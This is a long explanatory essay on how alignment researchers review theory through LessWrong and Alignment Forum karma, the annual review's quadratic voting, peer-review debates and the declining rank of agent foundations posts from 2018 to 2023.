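# How the AI alignment community reviews its own theory: annual votes, agenda surveys and public critique

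## Why alignment theory is judged on forums

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems, especially very capable ones, pursue the aims that people intend. Some researchers run experiments on trained models, while others work on theory, much of which has never gone through journal peer review. Theorists post their work on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where readers vote and comment on it and sometimes return a year or more later to judge whether it was any good. This informal review matters most for agent foundations, which seeks a mathematical or conceptual theory of agents, covering what it means for a system to decide, believe, have goals and reason about itself. Such a theory has no benchmark score, so outsiders have little to go on except other people's opinions of it.

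### An agent inside its own world

A chess program is separate from its board. It lists the moves, works out where each one leads and picks the best, and nothing on the board depends on how the program does this. An agent in the real world is part of the world it reasons about, which may also contain other things that copy or predict the agent. Researchers call the study of such agents embedded agency.

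The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, describes a case that shows the problem. The police have arrested a woman and her clone. Each will serve five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. Neither cares what happens to the other. If the woman treats the clone's choice as fixed, confessing looks better either way. She goes free instead of serving one year if the clone stays silent, and serves five years instead of ten if the clone confesses. But the clone reasons exactly as she does, so they will almost certainly choose alike, and the realistic outcomes are one year each or five years each.

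Under causal decision theory, the most popular academic account, an agent weighs the consequences of her own act, so the woman confesses. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a different rule in *Functional Decision Theory*. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did much of the early work on agent foundations. Under their rule, the woman considers what would happen if her decision procedure chose confession and what would happen if it chose silence. The clone runs the same procedure and would make the same choice, so silence gives the better result.

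The rule does not explain how the agent should evaluate an option she will not take. A decision procedure is a mathematical function, so it has only one output for a given input. To weigh the other option, she has to suppose that the function returns something it does not, which is like supposing that seven is even. As Schwarz points out, in mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so an agent reasoning this way could conclude that silence leads to one year in prison, or ten, or a pardon. Yudkowsky and Soares flagged this as the main open question for their theory. A related problem is how an agent should estimate the result of a calculation it has not finished, including its own. MIRI's best-known answer is logical induction, a 2016 method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them.

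### Two sites and a score

LessWrong is a public discussion site that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning. The LessWrong team launched the Alignment Forum, a members' site for alignment research, on 29 October 2018, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. It replaced the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI had built (MIRI, *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, 2018), so agent foundations was part of the site from the start. During the test period, the team asked 34 users how often they would like to see various kinds of post, on a scale of one to five. New theoretical research scored 4.4 and new machine-learning research 4.2.

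Those figures come from the forum's guide, *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), which also sets out who may publish. Between 50 and 100 members could post directly and promote other people's posts from LessWrong. Non-members could submit a piece and would get a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation for a rejection. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, where anyone can comment.

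Both sites use karma, the running total of readers' votes on a post or a user. Votes from users with more karma carry more weight, and each site keeps its own totals. The forum's founders listed "distributed rating of quality (i.e. “peer review”)" among their reasons for preferring a forum to a journal or conference.

### Why the journals saw so little of it

The reluctance to publish in journals predates the Alignment Forum. *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*, a LessWrong post from when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, argued that journal articles take a great deal of time, money and expertise, that novel work fares poorly in journals, and that reviewers have biases. It added that essays on websites seemed to have attracted more attention, and done more good, than the journal versions.

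Later complaints were more specific. In the discussion under *Review AI Alignment posts*, a LessWrong request for help designing a review process for the field, one commenter noted that a peer-reviewed venue that responds in four months is considered quick. The commenter added that few reviewers know alignment, so they object to things the author considers distractions, and that many put in little effort. Another reason the commenter gave, less flattering to alignment researchers, was that many of them had never learned to write the kind of paper that machine-learning conferences accept and had bad experiences when they tried.

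Some results had no obvious venue. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, a 2021 proposal, cited logical induction as hard to publish in traditional venues, and a commenter who opposed the proposal agreed on that point. But the commenter guessed that only about two great papers a year could not get into top AI journals. If that guess is roughly right, rejections explain only a small part of what is missing from the journals, and most of the rest was never submitted.

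Another commenter on the proposal suggested a reason for that. Researchers worried about catastrophic risk often choose a subject because academia neglects it, and once it becomes respectable, they and their funders tend to move on. If so, the shortage of willing journals results partly from how these researchers choose their problems, and better writing would not remove it.

Philosophy journals did, however, publish some of this work. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented functional decision theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*. Yudkowsky and Soares had submitted their earlier paper to a philosophy journal, with Schwarz as a referee, but the journal did not accept it after a round of revision. Whether a journal accepted the theory could therefore depend on how it was written up.

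### Four jobs and two judgements

Peer review does at least four jobs, and forums may be good at some and bad at others.

Peer review catches errors, though how many is uncertain. In *A Defense of Peer Review* (2024), Dan Elton found four studies in which experimenters planted mistakes in manuscripts; reviewers spotted 25, 15, 29 and 34 percent of them. All four used just two medical journals, so they are weak evidence of how well reviewers check proofs. Pure mathematics is closer to alignment theory. For *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* (2023), Greiffenhagen interviewed 95 editors and publishers of mathematics journals, who reported that refereeing one paper often takes several days or even weeks of actual work. One of them compared checking the details thoroughly to repeating an experimental scientist's experiments.

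Peer review also improves the text. Elton cites a 1994 study at a medical journal in which papers improved on 34 of 35 measures between submission and publication. The largest gains were in how authors discussed the limits and implications of their work. In alignment theory papers, this discussion is where an author explains why a theorem should matter for the safety of real systems.

The third job is filtering papers so that readers don't have to sort through them all. An editor told Greiffenhagen that journals which used to reject 70 percent of submissions now reject 90, although referees often disagree about which papers to keep. The fourth is certifying papers for hiring committees and funders, who cannot check the proof and so rely on the journal's name. How much the name helps depends on the journal's reputation. In the discussion of *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, one participant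 recalled safety researchers dismissing a paper as probably not worth reading because it had appeared in a journal on artificial general intelligence.

These jobs require reviewers to judge both whether the work is worth doing at all (a significance judgement) and whether its proofs, methods and claims hold up (a detail judgement). Top mathematics journals now make these judgements in sequence. Their editors first ask a senior mathematician for what Greiffenhagen calls a quick opinion on whether the results are important enough, assuming the proofs are right. One editor expected this to take between one and five minutes. Someone else, usually more junior, checks the proofs only if that opinion is favourable. Some large open-access journals instead ask referees only about soundness.

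Schwarz separated his view of the paper's conclusions from his view of whether it should be published. He thought the advice of functional decision theory "insane" in several cases, but did not count that against publication, since published papers seldom convince him either. He also granted that the paper made a significant point, but thought it failed on clarity, on its account of the existing literature and on the coherence of its arguments. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that they could easily adapt a standard theorem that derives expected-utility maximisation from simpler rules about preference. Schwarz replied that the theorem requires the agent's probabilities to stay coherent, and that supposing a mathematical falsehood arguably breaks that requirement. Few readers could have raised this objection, and an author can act on it.

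A commenter under *Review AI Alignment posts* observed that forum discussion contains many judgements of significance and few of detail. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind alignment researcher, expected formal reviews on the forum to follow the same pattern, with people repeating "the same old cruxes and disagreements". He added that academic reviewers can usually judge significance quickly by asking whether a paper makes progress on a problem their discipline already considers important. A mathematician can answer that in five minutes because mathematicians largely agree on what counts as important. Alignment researchers do not, and by Shah's account they often accept a work's technical claims while disagreeing sharply over whether it helps with alignment.

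### Whether comments can do a referee's work

Those who think comments are no substitute for refereeing point out that nobody has to comment on a post, whereas a journal editor assigns each paper to people who must read it. *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* says that posts on the Alignment Forum rarely drew comments as deep as a referee's report. *An Alignment Journal* (2026), written by the team preparing a dedicated journal, makes the same complaint, calling forum feedback "extremely uneven and illegible" and noting that only the most popular work tends to receive deep expert review. This system serves agent foundations poorly, because few people can follow the proofs and even fewer will do so without being asked.

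A large number of comments does not make up for this. Elton looked at a psychology paper that its author had published in his own newsletter, where it drew more than 100 comments. Elton estimated that only 5 to 10 percent of them offered criticism or anything scientifically useful, even though any reader could follow the subject.

The other side doubts that referees do much better. A former neuroscientist, commenting under *Publish or perish*, a LessWrong post that urges researchers to try for academic publication, called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown on the exchange of ideas". The commenter argued that experts discuss journal articles in private but posts in the open. A physicist in the discussion of the 2021 proposal was harsher, saying that the only useful thing a reviewer had pointed out in several refereed papers was a typo in an equation. The rest was gatekeeping, which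 the physicist took to be the main function of peer review. The physicist later softened, partly after hearing that the process sometimes works well, and partly after reflecting that a direct request to review a piece might draw more effort than an open invitation to comment.

On this second view, the real checking happens before publication, when authors circulate drafts among colleagues as shared documents. Supporters of a new journal largely agreed. The 2021 proposal called these private comments the only actual peer review that such research received from people who knew the subject. In the discussion of *Review AI Alignment posts*, Shah similarly said that he gives feedback directly to researchers whose work he thinks is promising. He guessed that making it public would take perhaps ten times the effort, because he would have to write for readers of very different backgrounds and hold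 himself to a higher standard.

Private comments can catch errors and improve a draft, possibly better than a stranger's report would. But readers don't see them, and can at best guess from the acknowledgements that someone competent has checked the work. Newcomers without the right contacts get no such comments. A commenter in the same discussion also argued that authors left to themselves will ask for too little criticism from people who think differently, because it is uncomfortable to receive and laborious to give. Filtering and certification have to happen in public, and the only routine public signals on the forums are karma and promotion by a member.

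LessWrong's annual review is meant to add a slower signal. Users nominate, review and vote on posts at least about a year old, but the resulting ranking may reflect only how many people had already read and liked a post, rather than its quality. Between 2022 and 2025, several people also surveyed the field's agendas, which are named lines of research, each with its own account of the problem and of how the work would help. Someone covering dozens of agendas may be able to judge only what is clear to an outsider. Long public critiques have room for definitions and proofs, though critics may not have used it and may have discussed only whether the research was worth doing. Paid experts and conference referees have assessed similar work, and what they noticed gives some indication of what the forums miss. Attempts to build a dedicated review process, from 2021 to 2026, give some evidence of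 whether enough qualified people would do the reviewing.

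## How the LessWrong annual review counts votes

The LessWrong team ran its first annual review in the winter of 2019–20, covering posts from 2018, and has run one every winter since. Each review covers one calendar year and opens about eleven months after that year ends, so the newest posts are almost a year old and the oldest almost two. LessWrong describes the process as "kind of like our site's peer review process" and says it waits because by then the initial hype has faded and flaws have had time to surface. The 2024 Review opened on 1 December 2025, and the results came out on 7 February 2026. If the team keeps to that timetable, the review of posts from 2025 will open in December 2026.

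### Nomination, review and vote

The annual review usually takes about two months. For the first two weeks, users cast preliminary votes, and any post that gets two votes goes forward. Users then have four weeks to write reviews and debate the posts. A post needs at least one written review to reach the final ballot, which stays open for two weeks. The top 50 posts now go on the site's "Best of LessWrong" page, and the early annual reviews also led to printed books.

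Most posts drop out well before the final ballot. Users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024 and nominated 671 of them, but only 196 received both a written review and a positive vote total. A year earlier, 209 of 662 nominated posts got that far. To reach the final ballot, a post on agent foundations needs two people to nominate it and one to review it. The reviewer may be the post's author, since authors wrote some of the reviews in the first run. The review requirement is meant to make someone look at the post again, though the reviewer doesn't have to check anything. The organisers of a similar review on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, copied the rule for this reason. One of them explained in *Decade Review update* that they wanted people to reconsider old posts, which might otherwise be "just riding on their original karma".

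The team said the review had three aims: to show users what the community as a whole thought of particular posts and of the progress made, to give authors better long-term incentives and feedback, and to produce a curated collection of the year's best writing. It set these aims because it thought karma and comments pushed authors towards exciting or controversial posts. Rigorous posts often drew few comments because they left less to criticise or took expertise to criticise. Much of agent foundations fits that description, so a review that met these aims should have helped it.

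### What a vote costs

The final ballot uses quadratic voting, in which each extra vote on the same post takes more points than the last. Ben Pace, a member of the LessWrong team, proposed it in *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review* (2019) and set out the rules in *Voting Phase of 2018 LW Review* (2020). Each voter had 500 points. The first vote on a post took one point, the second took two more, and the nth took n more, so n votes on one post took 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n+1)/2 points. Negative votes took as many points as positive ones.

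Pace's sample ballot gave five votes to one post (15 points), eight to another (36 points) and one to a third (1 point), using 52 points for 14 votes. Putting all 14 votes on one post would have used 105 points. A voter could give a single post at most 31 votes, which would use 496 points.

Voters first sorted posts into five groups, from "No" and "Neutral" up to "Crucial". The software then did these sums for them, converting the groups into votes that they could adjust. Raemon, another member of the team, acknowledged while planning the ballot that it was lopsided, with one group below neutral and three above. Voters who wanted to express stronger dislike had to do so when adjusting their votes.

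Each extra vote for a post takes more points than the last, which is meant to reveal how much voters care. If every vote took the same number of points, a voter would do best to spend them all on one favourite. When the nth vote takes n points, the voter keeps adding votes to a post until the next one takes more points than it seems worth. Someone who thinks another vote is worth up to eight points on one post and up to four on another casts eight votes for the first and four for the second, in proportion to how strongly they feel about each.

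Lalley and Weyl (2018) showed in *Quadratic Voting* that the price of the next vote rises in proportion to the votes already bought only if the total cost is quadratic. Pace had guessed that any rising price would work, but if the total cost grew with the cube of the number of votes, a voter who cared four times as much about one post as another would cast only about twice as many votes for it.

Their result also assumes that each vote is worth the same to the voter as the last, which the planned book made doubtful. A commenter on Pace's proposal pointed out that once a post had enough votes to get into the book, further votes for it were wasted. Voters who expected the *Embedded Agency* series to get in easily might use their points elsewhere, and if many voters reasoned this way, the series would score too low. Any such effect was too small to keep the series' opening post from coming first.

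Casting n votes on a post took n(n+1)/2 points, not n² as some discussion of the results assumed. One voter spent 465 of 500 points on a vote of −30 against a post called *Realism about Rationality*. Thirty votes take exactly 465 points under n(n+1)/2, but would take 900 under n², more than anyone had. A programming error is further evidence for the first formula. The software deducted too few points for negative votes, as if each vote were one step smaller, which is what happens when a negative number is put into n(n+1)/2. For example, −3 gives 3 points, when three votes should take 6. Squaring would not have caused this error, because it gives the same result for positive and negative numbers.

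### Saving points by voting everything down

The mistaken formula also affected a discussion of tactics. A commenter on the first results noticed that voters could save points by subtracting one from every vote, including the neutral ones. Another commenter replied that the problem was worse, and gave the example of a voter who casts ten votes for each of five posts and leaves another 45 at zero. Lowering the five to nine and the rest to −1 preserves the gaps between posts, so the ballot has the same effect on the ranking. The second commenter calculated that this would save 50 points, reducing the total from 500 to 450. Under LessWrong's actual formula, the total falls from 5 × 55 = 275 points to 5 × 45 + 45 = 270, a saving of five.

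The number of points a voter frees by subtracting one from every vote depends on the ballot. Lowering a positive vote from n to n−1 frees n points, lowering a neutral vote to −1 uses one point, and lowering a negative vote further uses more than one. For example, suppose a voter considers 75 posts, leaves 53 neutral, gives 18 six votes each and gives the other four −2 each. These strengths are invented, but the proportions of positive, negative and neutral votes are close to the average in the first review. The ballot uses 390 points. Subtracting one from every vote reduces that to 347, leaving 43 points for the voter's favourites.

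Few voters seem to have lowered all their votes by the same amount. One voter admitted to subtracting two from every vote and doubted that anyone else had. That voter also pointed out that authors, who could not vote on their own posts, had a selfish reason to mark all the others down. Commenters suggested shifting each ballot so that its votes averaged zero, which would remove any gain from lowering them all. One participant objected that a positive number should mean the voter liked the post, and that the charts of votes were easier to read that way.

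The first vote on a post uses only one point, which also encourages factional voting. In a later review, a commenter noted that readers who visit only for the AI posts could put +1 on all of those and −1 on everything else, widening the gap between the two groups of posts by two votes. Readers who dislike the AI posts can do the reverse. LessWrong ranks both kinds of post in a single list, so each side can gain from this. A voting theorist who commented on Pace's proposal had worried that quadratic voting is no better than other methods, and possibly worse, when groups vote strategically, and saw about a 50% chance that the scheme was a bad idea. But after more discussion, the theorist called the review "nearly the ideal use case for quadratic voting", because the users were engaged, shared many values and were not very factional.

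### The first count

Only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote in the first review, and 59 of the 430 eligible users (about 14 percent) did. They could vote on 75 posts, 20 of them about AI, according to Pace's *2018 Review* (2020). Thirty-nine users wrote 120 reviews.

The typical post drew votes from 17 of the 59 voters, so about 71 percent of all possible votes were neutral (zero). While voting was open, one voter complained that the ballot did not distinguish a considered neutral vote from a post not yet looked at. Voters could also leave a zero because they could not follow the post's argument. For technical posts, unread posts and arguments voters could not follow are probably both common reasons for a zero.

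Pace had anticipated this problem for alignment posts in his proposal, writing that many users could not tell which ones were good. Part of his answer was that they could rely on people they trusted, and he named Paul Christiano, Wei Dai and Abram Demski among those he relied on himself. This is a sensible way for one reader to decide what to read, but if 20 voters follow the same three researchers, the total appears to show 20 people agreeing when it reflects only three judgements.

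Voters did not need to spend long on each post. Pace thought he could fill in a ballot for 75 posts in about 20 minutes and then return to it a few days later, while Raemon needed about two hours of hard work. That works out to between 16 and 96 seconds per post, much like the quick opinion on importance that mathematics editors ask for before anyone checks the proofs. Many voters had read the posts when they came out, and the written reviews appeared beside the ballot, so voters could draw on earlier thought. But they probably didn't check many details while voting. They were judging each post's significance, and any judgement of its details had to come from the reviews.

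With so few voters, one to three people could noticeably change a post's rank. Pace estimated that a change of 10 to 15 in a post's score would move it about ten places, and two or three people with moderate opinions, or one with a very strong opinion, could cause that. By the same estimate, the vote of −30 could move a post 20 places or more in the crowded middle of the list. He concluded that the ranking was accurate to within about ten places, although he thought it very unlikely that the posts at the very top would have ended up much lower. He based this on how close together the scores were. He did not estimate how much the ranking would have changed if a different 59 of the 430 eligible users had voted, and that change could be larger.

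The team also mistakenly showed every voter the posts in the same order for roughly the first half of the voting period, starting with those that had the fewest nominations. When a user pointed this out, the team checked and found that posts near the top were getting 25 to 50 percent more votes. It then shuffled the order for each voter, and by the end the difference was 15 to 30 percent. Pace thought the effect on the results was pretty small, but for a post with 17 voters, that difference means roughly three to five extra people, about as many as he thought could move a post by ten places. The actual shifts were probably smaller, because extra voters do not all push a post in the same direction. The error did not help popular posts in particular, because the posts at the top of the list had only two nominations each.

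The error that deducted too few points for negative votes had less effect. Correcting it put 18 voters over budget, so the team weakened each of their negative votes by one. This moved a few posts by one place and even fewer by two or three. The team also threw out a ballot that used 10,000 points, because scaling it down to 500 would have turned most of its votes into zeros and they did not want to guess what the voter would have preferred.

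### Who votes, and how much each vote counts

For the second review, the team also let users with less than 1,000 karma vote. According to *2019 Review* (2021), 88 people took part, 61 of them with at least 1,000 karma, and the team gave more weight to those 61 when choosing posts for the book. Turnout had grown to 408 by the 2023 Review, then fell to 363 a year later.

| Review | Voters | Posts ranked | Whose votes counted |
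|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 59 | 75 | Only users with 1,000 karma or more |
| 2019 | 88 | 116 | All voters, with more weight for 1,000 karma or more |
| 2023 | 408 | 209 | All voters, weighted by strong-vote power |
| 2024 | 363 | 196 | All voters, weighted by strong-vote power |

The later figures overstate how many people looked across the whole list. The team asked everyone to vote on at least six posts, but only 161 of 408 voters did so in the 2023 Review and 135 of 363 in the 2024 Review. In both years, more than 60 percent of voters voted on five posts at most, out of about 200. In the first review's voting thread, an organiser argued that the review had an advantage over karma because it forced people to ask whether one post was better than another and to work out what makes a post good. Someone who votes on two posts does very little of this, and most likely picks two they already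 knew.

Admitting more voters made little difference to which posts did well. In the second and third reviews, users with at least 1,000 karma chose almost the same top ten as the full electorate. But for posts from 2020, the full electorate put a guide to estimating Covid risk first, while the higher-karma users preferred a draft report on when advanced AI would arrive. Alignment Forum voters also chose the AI report, by a wide margin. When the team counted only their ballots in the first review, a technical post called *Are Minimal Circuits Daemon Free?* moved into the overall top ten.

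The team later settled on a fixed rule under which votes from users with 1,000 karma or more counted three times as much as anyone else's. In *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (2025), Raemon objected that this gave too much power to people who had just passed 1,000 karma and too little to people who had shown good judgement over many years. From the 2023 Review onwards, the team multiplied each review vote by the user's strong-vote power, which is how much that user's strongest karma vote adds to a post. Users reach a power of about six fairly quickly, most long-term users have eight or nine, and a few have as much as 14. Each further step takes roughly twice as much karma as the one before, which limits the range.

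Under this system, a +4 vote adds 24 to a post's score if the voter has a power of six, and 56 if the voter has a power of 14. Raemon admitted that karma was "a pretty messy indicator". Karma records how much other readers liked someone's posts and comments on every subject, including parenting, politics and fiction. The vote of an academic decision theorist who joined LessWrong to vote on a decision theory post would count for less than that of a popular essayist who had never studied the field. The published charts show votes before multiplication, because the multiplied figures might reveal who had cast them, so outsiders cannot work out how much the weighting changed the ranking.

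### Why a total favours posts that many people read

A post's score is the sum of its votes, so it depends on how many people voted as well as on what they thought. Suppose 15 voters read a technical post and each give it +4, while 50 voters read an accessible essay and each give it +2. The technical post scores 60 and the essay scores 100, even though the technical post's readers rated it much higher.

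Quadratic voting increases the essay's advantage. A vote of +4 uses ten points and a vote of +2 uses three, so the 15 readers use 150 points in total, as do the 50 readers. The essay still scores two-thirds higher, because mild support from many people uses fewer points per unit of score than strong support from a few. To overtake it, the 15 readers would each have to vote +7, which would raise their total score to 105 and use 420 points.

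Weighting by karma can offset this if the readers of technical posts are mostly long-standing users. If the 15 readers have a strong-vote power of nine and the 50 readers have a power of five, the technical post wins by 540 to 500. If both groups have the same power, the essay keeps its lead. Which case is closer to agent foundations depends on who reads those posts, and the published results do not show who does.

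Total votes are a reasonable measure for choosing what goes in a book for general readers. If 50 people found an essay useful and 15 found a theorem useful, the essay may well be the better choice. In the first review, someone replied to a worried voter that it was fine for votes to follow what people had actually read. But the total does not help a reader judge whether the theorem is any good, because the 35 extra people who voted for the essay lowered the theorem's rank without knowing anything about it.

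Averaging the votes instead could let three enthusiasts send an obscure post to the top. The organisers also would not know which zeros to include, because a zero on the first ballot could mean either that the voter was indifferent or that they had not read the post. The organisers could have asked voters to mark the posts they had read, then published both the number of readers and their average opinion. The score combines the two into a single number.

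### Whether the ranking follows karma

The organisers hoped that the review would provide information that karma did not. Habryka, who wrote part of *2019 Review*, reported "little correlation" between the vote results and karma in both of the first two reviews. He called this an important check on whether the review was worth the effort, arguing that if the two rankings had been nearly the same, anyone could have sorted the site's posts by karma instead.

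He did not give a figure, but a commenter on the first results had already calculated one from the published spreadsheet. Across the 75 posts, the correlation between karma and review score was 0.355, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. One post, *Affordance Widths*, scored −140, largely because voters objected to its author. Without it, the correlation rose to 0.425. Using each post's rank instead of its score gave about 0.46.

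These correlations are moderate. Each measure accounts for between 13 and 21 percent of the variation in the other (the square of the correlation). Habryka was right that the review did not simply reproduce the karma ranking, but "little" understates the connection. Raemon noted in *Reviewing the Review* (2020) that the post with the most karma in 2018, *Arbital Postmortem*, was not featured in the review.

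The calculation may also understate how far popularity affected the result. It covers only nominated posts, and nomination had already removed most of the posts that readers had ignored. Leaving those out tends to hide a relationship that would be obvious across the whole year's posts. Noise in the votes has a similar effect, because a score that would have been quite different with another set of voters cannot match karma closely, even if karma and the voters' real opinions agree. This weakens Habryka's check, because a random ranking would have passed it too.

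Even an exact figure would not show the cause. The people who voted in the review were often the same people who had given the karma, and their tastes had presumably not changed. Another commenter suggested that posts with more karma stay on the front page longer, so more people read them and can vote for them a year later. The summed-score effect would then carry over into the review. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know whether high-karma posts had more voters or whether each voter liked them more.

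The commenters also found that review scores rose fairly steadily with karma up to about 150, but not beyond that. One took this as weak evidence that the most popular posts had gained votes because they already had votes. Another pointed out that until 1 June 2018, every karma vote counted at the user's full strength, and only after that could users choose between a weak vote and a strong one. Popular posts from early in the year may therefore have received more karma than they would have later.

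### Early votes and later standing

There is experimental evidence that positive votes attract more positive votes. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly gave some new comments on a social news site a positive vote, gave others a negative vote and left the rest alone. The assignment was random, so differences in quality could not explain the results. A positive first vote made the next reader 32 percent more likely to vote positively and raised the comment's final rating by 25 percent on average. Negative votes had no such lasting effect, because other users tended to correct them.

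The experiment supports the idea that LessWrong karma depends partly on luck in the first hours. How far this applies to the annual review is less clear. The experiment used short comments on a news site, where a vote takes a second, and the strength of the effect varied with the topic. Review voters cast a separate vote long after the post appeared, and some of them have just read a critical review of it. That should weaken any direct influence from the old karma score. But a lucky post also gained more readers in its first week, and some of them will vote in the review a year later.

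An author's reputation may matter even more. Raemon's main complaint about the first review was that voting had felt more like "ranking posts by prestige" than ranking them by truth or usefulness. He thought the result had mostly come out well anyway, because prestige on LessWrong depends partly on being right. His main example was *Affordance Widths*, which he did not think was among the best posts of the year, but he doubted it would have scored −140 if voters had not known who wrote it. One person who had voted against it replied that they had thought the essay mediocre and had also considered who wrote it, because they took the vote to be about whether the post should go in the book.

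Nothing on the ballot contradicted that voter's view. Voters gave each post a single score to cover whether it was true, whether it had been useful and whether LessWrong should present it to the public. Raemon wanted to ask these questions separately the next time. The team had avoided doing so in the first review because voters would know that their answers affected the book. People who answered honestly about quality would then have had less influence than people who used the quality question to get posts into the book or keep them out.

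Some in the community argue that when nobody can reliably tell good alignment research from bad, research counts as good if high-status researchers think it is. Newcomers then gain status by doing work that already meets those researchers' definition and by sharing their beliefs, and those who succeed go on to judge the next newcomers. A mistaken idea of good research can last a long time this way without anyone acting in bad faith. The risk is greatest where there is little outside evidence to correct it, as in agent foundations.

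LessWrong's vote weighting creates a loop of this kind. Authors earn karma when established users like their posts, that karma gives their review votes more weight, and the review gives its winners lasting prominence on the site. If the established users have good judgement, the loop gives more influence to people who share it, as Raemon intended. It is impossible to tell from the votes alone whether they do, because high-karma voters and high-karma authors would agree in either case.

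One proposed remedy was to hold competitions in which assessors compare two anonymous alignment proposals and judge which one deals better with each possible safety problem. The annual review could not easily hide names, because by the time voting opens, the posts have been on the site under their authors' names for a year or more, and many voters have already discussed them with their authors.

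## Where foundational agency posts ranked, 2018 to 2024

A post on agent foundations topped the first annual review. No agent foundations post from 2021, 2022 or 2023 ranked higher than 14th. Most of the decline came between the 2020 and 2021 posts, too early for experiments on language models to explain it.

### Which posts count as foundational

LessWrong does not label posts as foundational agency work, so counting them requires a rule. The counts below include a post if it mainly states, proves, explains or criticises a general theory of agents. Such a theory might cover what makes something an agent or an optimiser (a system that steers the world towards some outcome), how an agent should form beliefs and make decisions, or how it should represent the world. The counts leave out forecasts, strategy, experiments on trained models and advice for human thinkers. They include work on natural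 abstractions, the idea that very different minds will tend to settle on the same high-level concepts. The researcher John Wentworth has done the most to develop this idea.

Posts that argue about whether this research is worth doing, without adding to it, are excluded. Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, second in 2018, is a dialogue defending MIRI's abstract work. Wentworth's *The Plan* (22nd in 2021) and *Why Agent Foundations? An Overly Abstract Explanation* (42nd in 2022) are excluded for the same reason. Posts about how training might give an AI system goals of its own belong to a neighbouring subject, so *Risks from Learned Optimization* (second in 2019) and *Reward is not the optimization target* (fifth in 2022) are also excluded.

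The other borderline posts, which are also excluded, are *Robustness to Scale* (joint 15th in 2018), *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* from 2019, *Alignment By Default* from 2020, and three posts from 2022: *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority* (17th), *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (23rd) and *Introduction to abstract entropy* (30th).

| Review | Posts ranked | Highest foundational posts | Foundational posts in top 50 |
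|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 75 | *Embedded Agents* (1st), *Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* (6th), *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (13th) | 5 |
| 2019 | 116 | *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (3rd), *Selection vs Control* (11th) | At least 3 |
| 2020 | 121 | *The ground of optimization* (10th or 11th) | At least 6 |
| 2021 | 149 | *Finite Factored Sets* (24th), *Selection Theorems* (25th) | 2 |
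| 2022 | 161 | *Threat-Resistant Bargaining Megapost* (21st), *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (27th) | 2 |
| 2023 | 209 | *Natural Abstractions: Key claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (14th), *Natural Latents: The Math* (17th), *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023* (47th) | 3 |
| 2024 | 196 | Not counted | Not counted |

The 2021 to 2023 ranks come from *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*, *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* and *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*. All three lists number the posts from 0, so each rank here is one higher than the number in the list. The 2023 list has 214 entries, although its introduction gives 209. The 2019 ranks reflect only voters with at least 1,000 karma.

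The top-50 counts for 2019 and 2020 come from *reviewWinnerCategories.ts*, a file in LessWrong's code that sorts the winners of the first five reviews by subject. The file includes the posts that came 51st in 2021 and 2022, so it may also include those that came 51st in 2019 and 2020. The counts are minimums because they cover only the file's AI heading, and LessWrong filed at least one foundational post from 2018 under rationality. The three posts from 2019 are the two in the table and *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. The six from 2020 are *The ground of optimization*, *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, *The Pointers Problem*, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, and introductions to two mathematical frameworks, Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism.

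The borderline cases matter most in 2022. If we add all of them except the posts about training, the top-50 counts from 2018 to 2023 become 7, 4, 7, 3, 6 and 3. By that count, 2022 looks much like 2020, and only 2021 and 2023 look poor. But even with the borderline cases included, no foundational agency post from 2021 to 2023 ranked higher than 14th.

The count stops at 2023. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, took first place in the 2024 Review and had six posts in the top 50. His long essay on decision theory, *Can you control the past?*, ranked 76th among the posts of 2021.

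### A longer ballot

The top 50 became harder to reach as the ballot grew, covering two-thirds of the posts in 2018 but less than a quarter in 2023. Comparing the top quarter of each ballot adjusts for this. Foundational posts held three of the 19 places in the top quarter in 2018, or 16 percent. They held two of 37 in 2021, two of 40 in 2022 and three of 52 in 2023, which is 5 or 6 percent each year. The longer ballot therefore explains some of the fall in the raw counts, but foundational posts' share of the top quarter also fell.

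A shortage of posts does not explain it either, at least in 2021. Five foundational posts reached the ballot in 2018, and about a dozen did in 2021 and again in 2023. They made up 7 percent of the ballot in 2018, 8 or 9 percent in 2021, about 4 percent in 2022 and 6 percent in 2023. But they finished lower in 2021 and 2023 than in 2018. The middle one of the five came 13th out of 75 in 2018, while the typical foundational post finished about halfway down the list in 2021 and about a third of the way down in 2023.

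### Whether language models pushed them out

The boom in language models is the most obvious possible explanation for these rankings. In *Vote in the LessWrong Review*, the voting thread for the posts of 2022, a commenter wrote that AI had been "The Topic since 2022" and that the readership had moved dramatically towards it. The commenter argued that if AI posts took the top seven places, that would not make them better than the best posts on other subjects, and suggested splitting the ranking into two lists of 25.

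AI posts took the top seven places that year. Two years earlier, a user sorted the leading posts of 2020 into seven groups for *2020 Review Article*, and only one group covered alignment.

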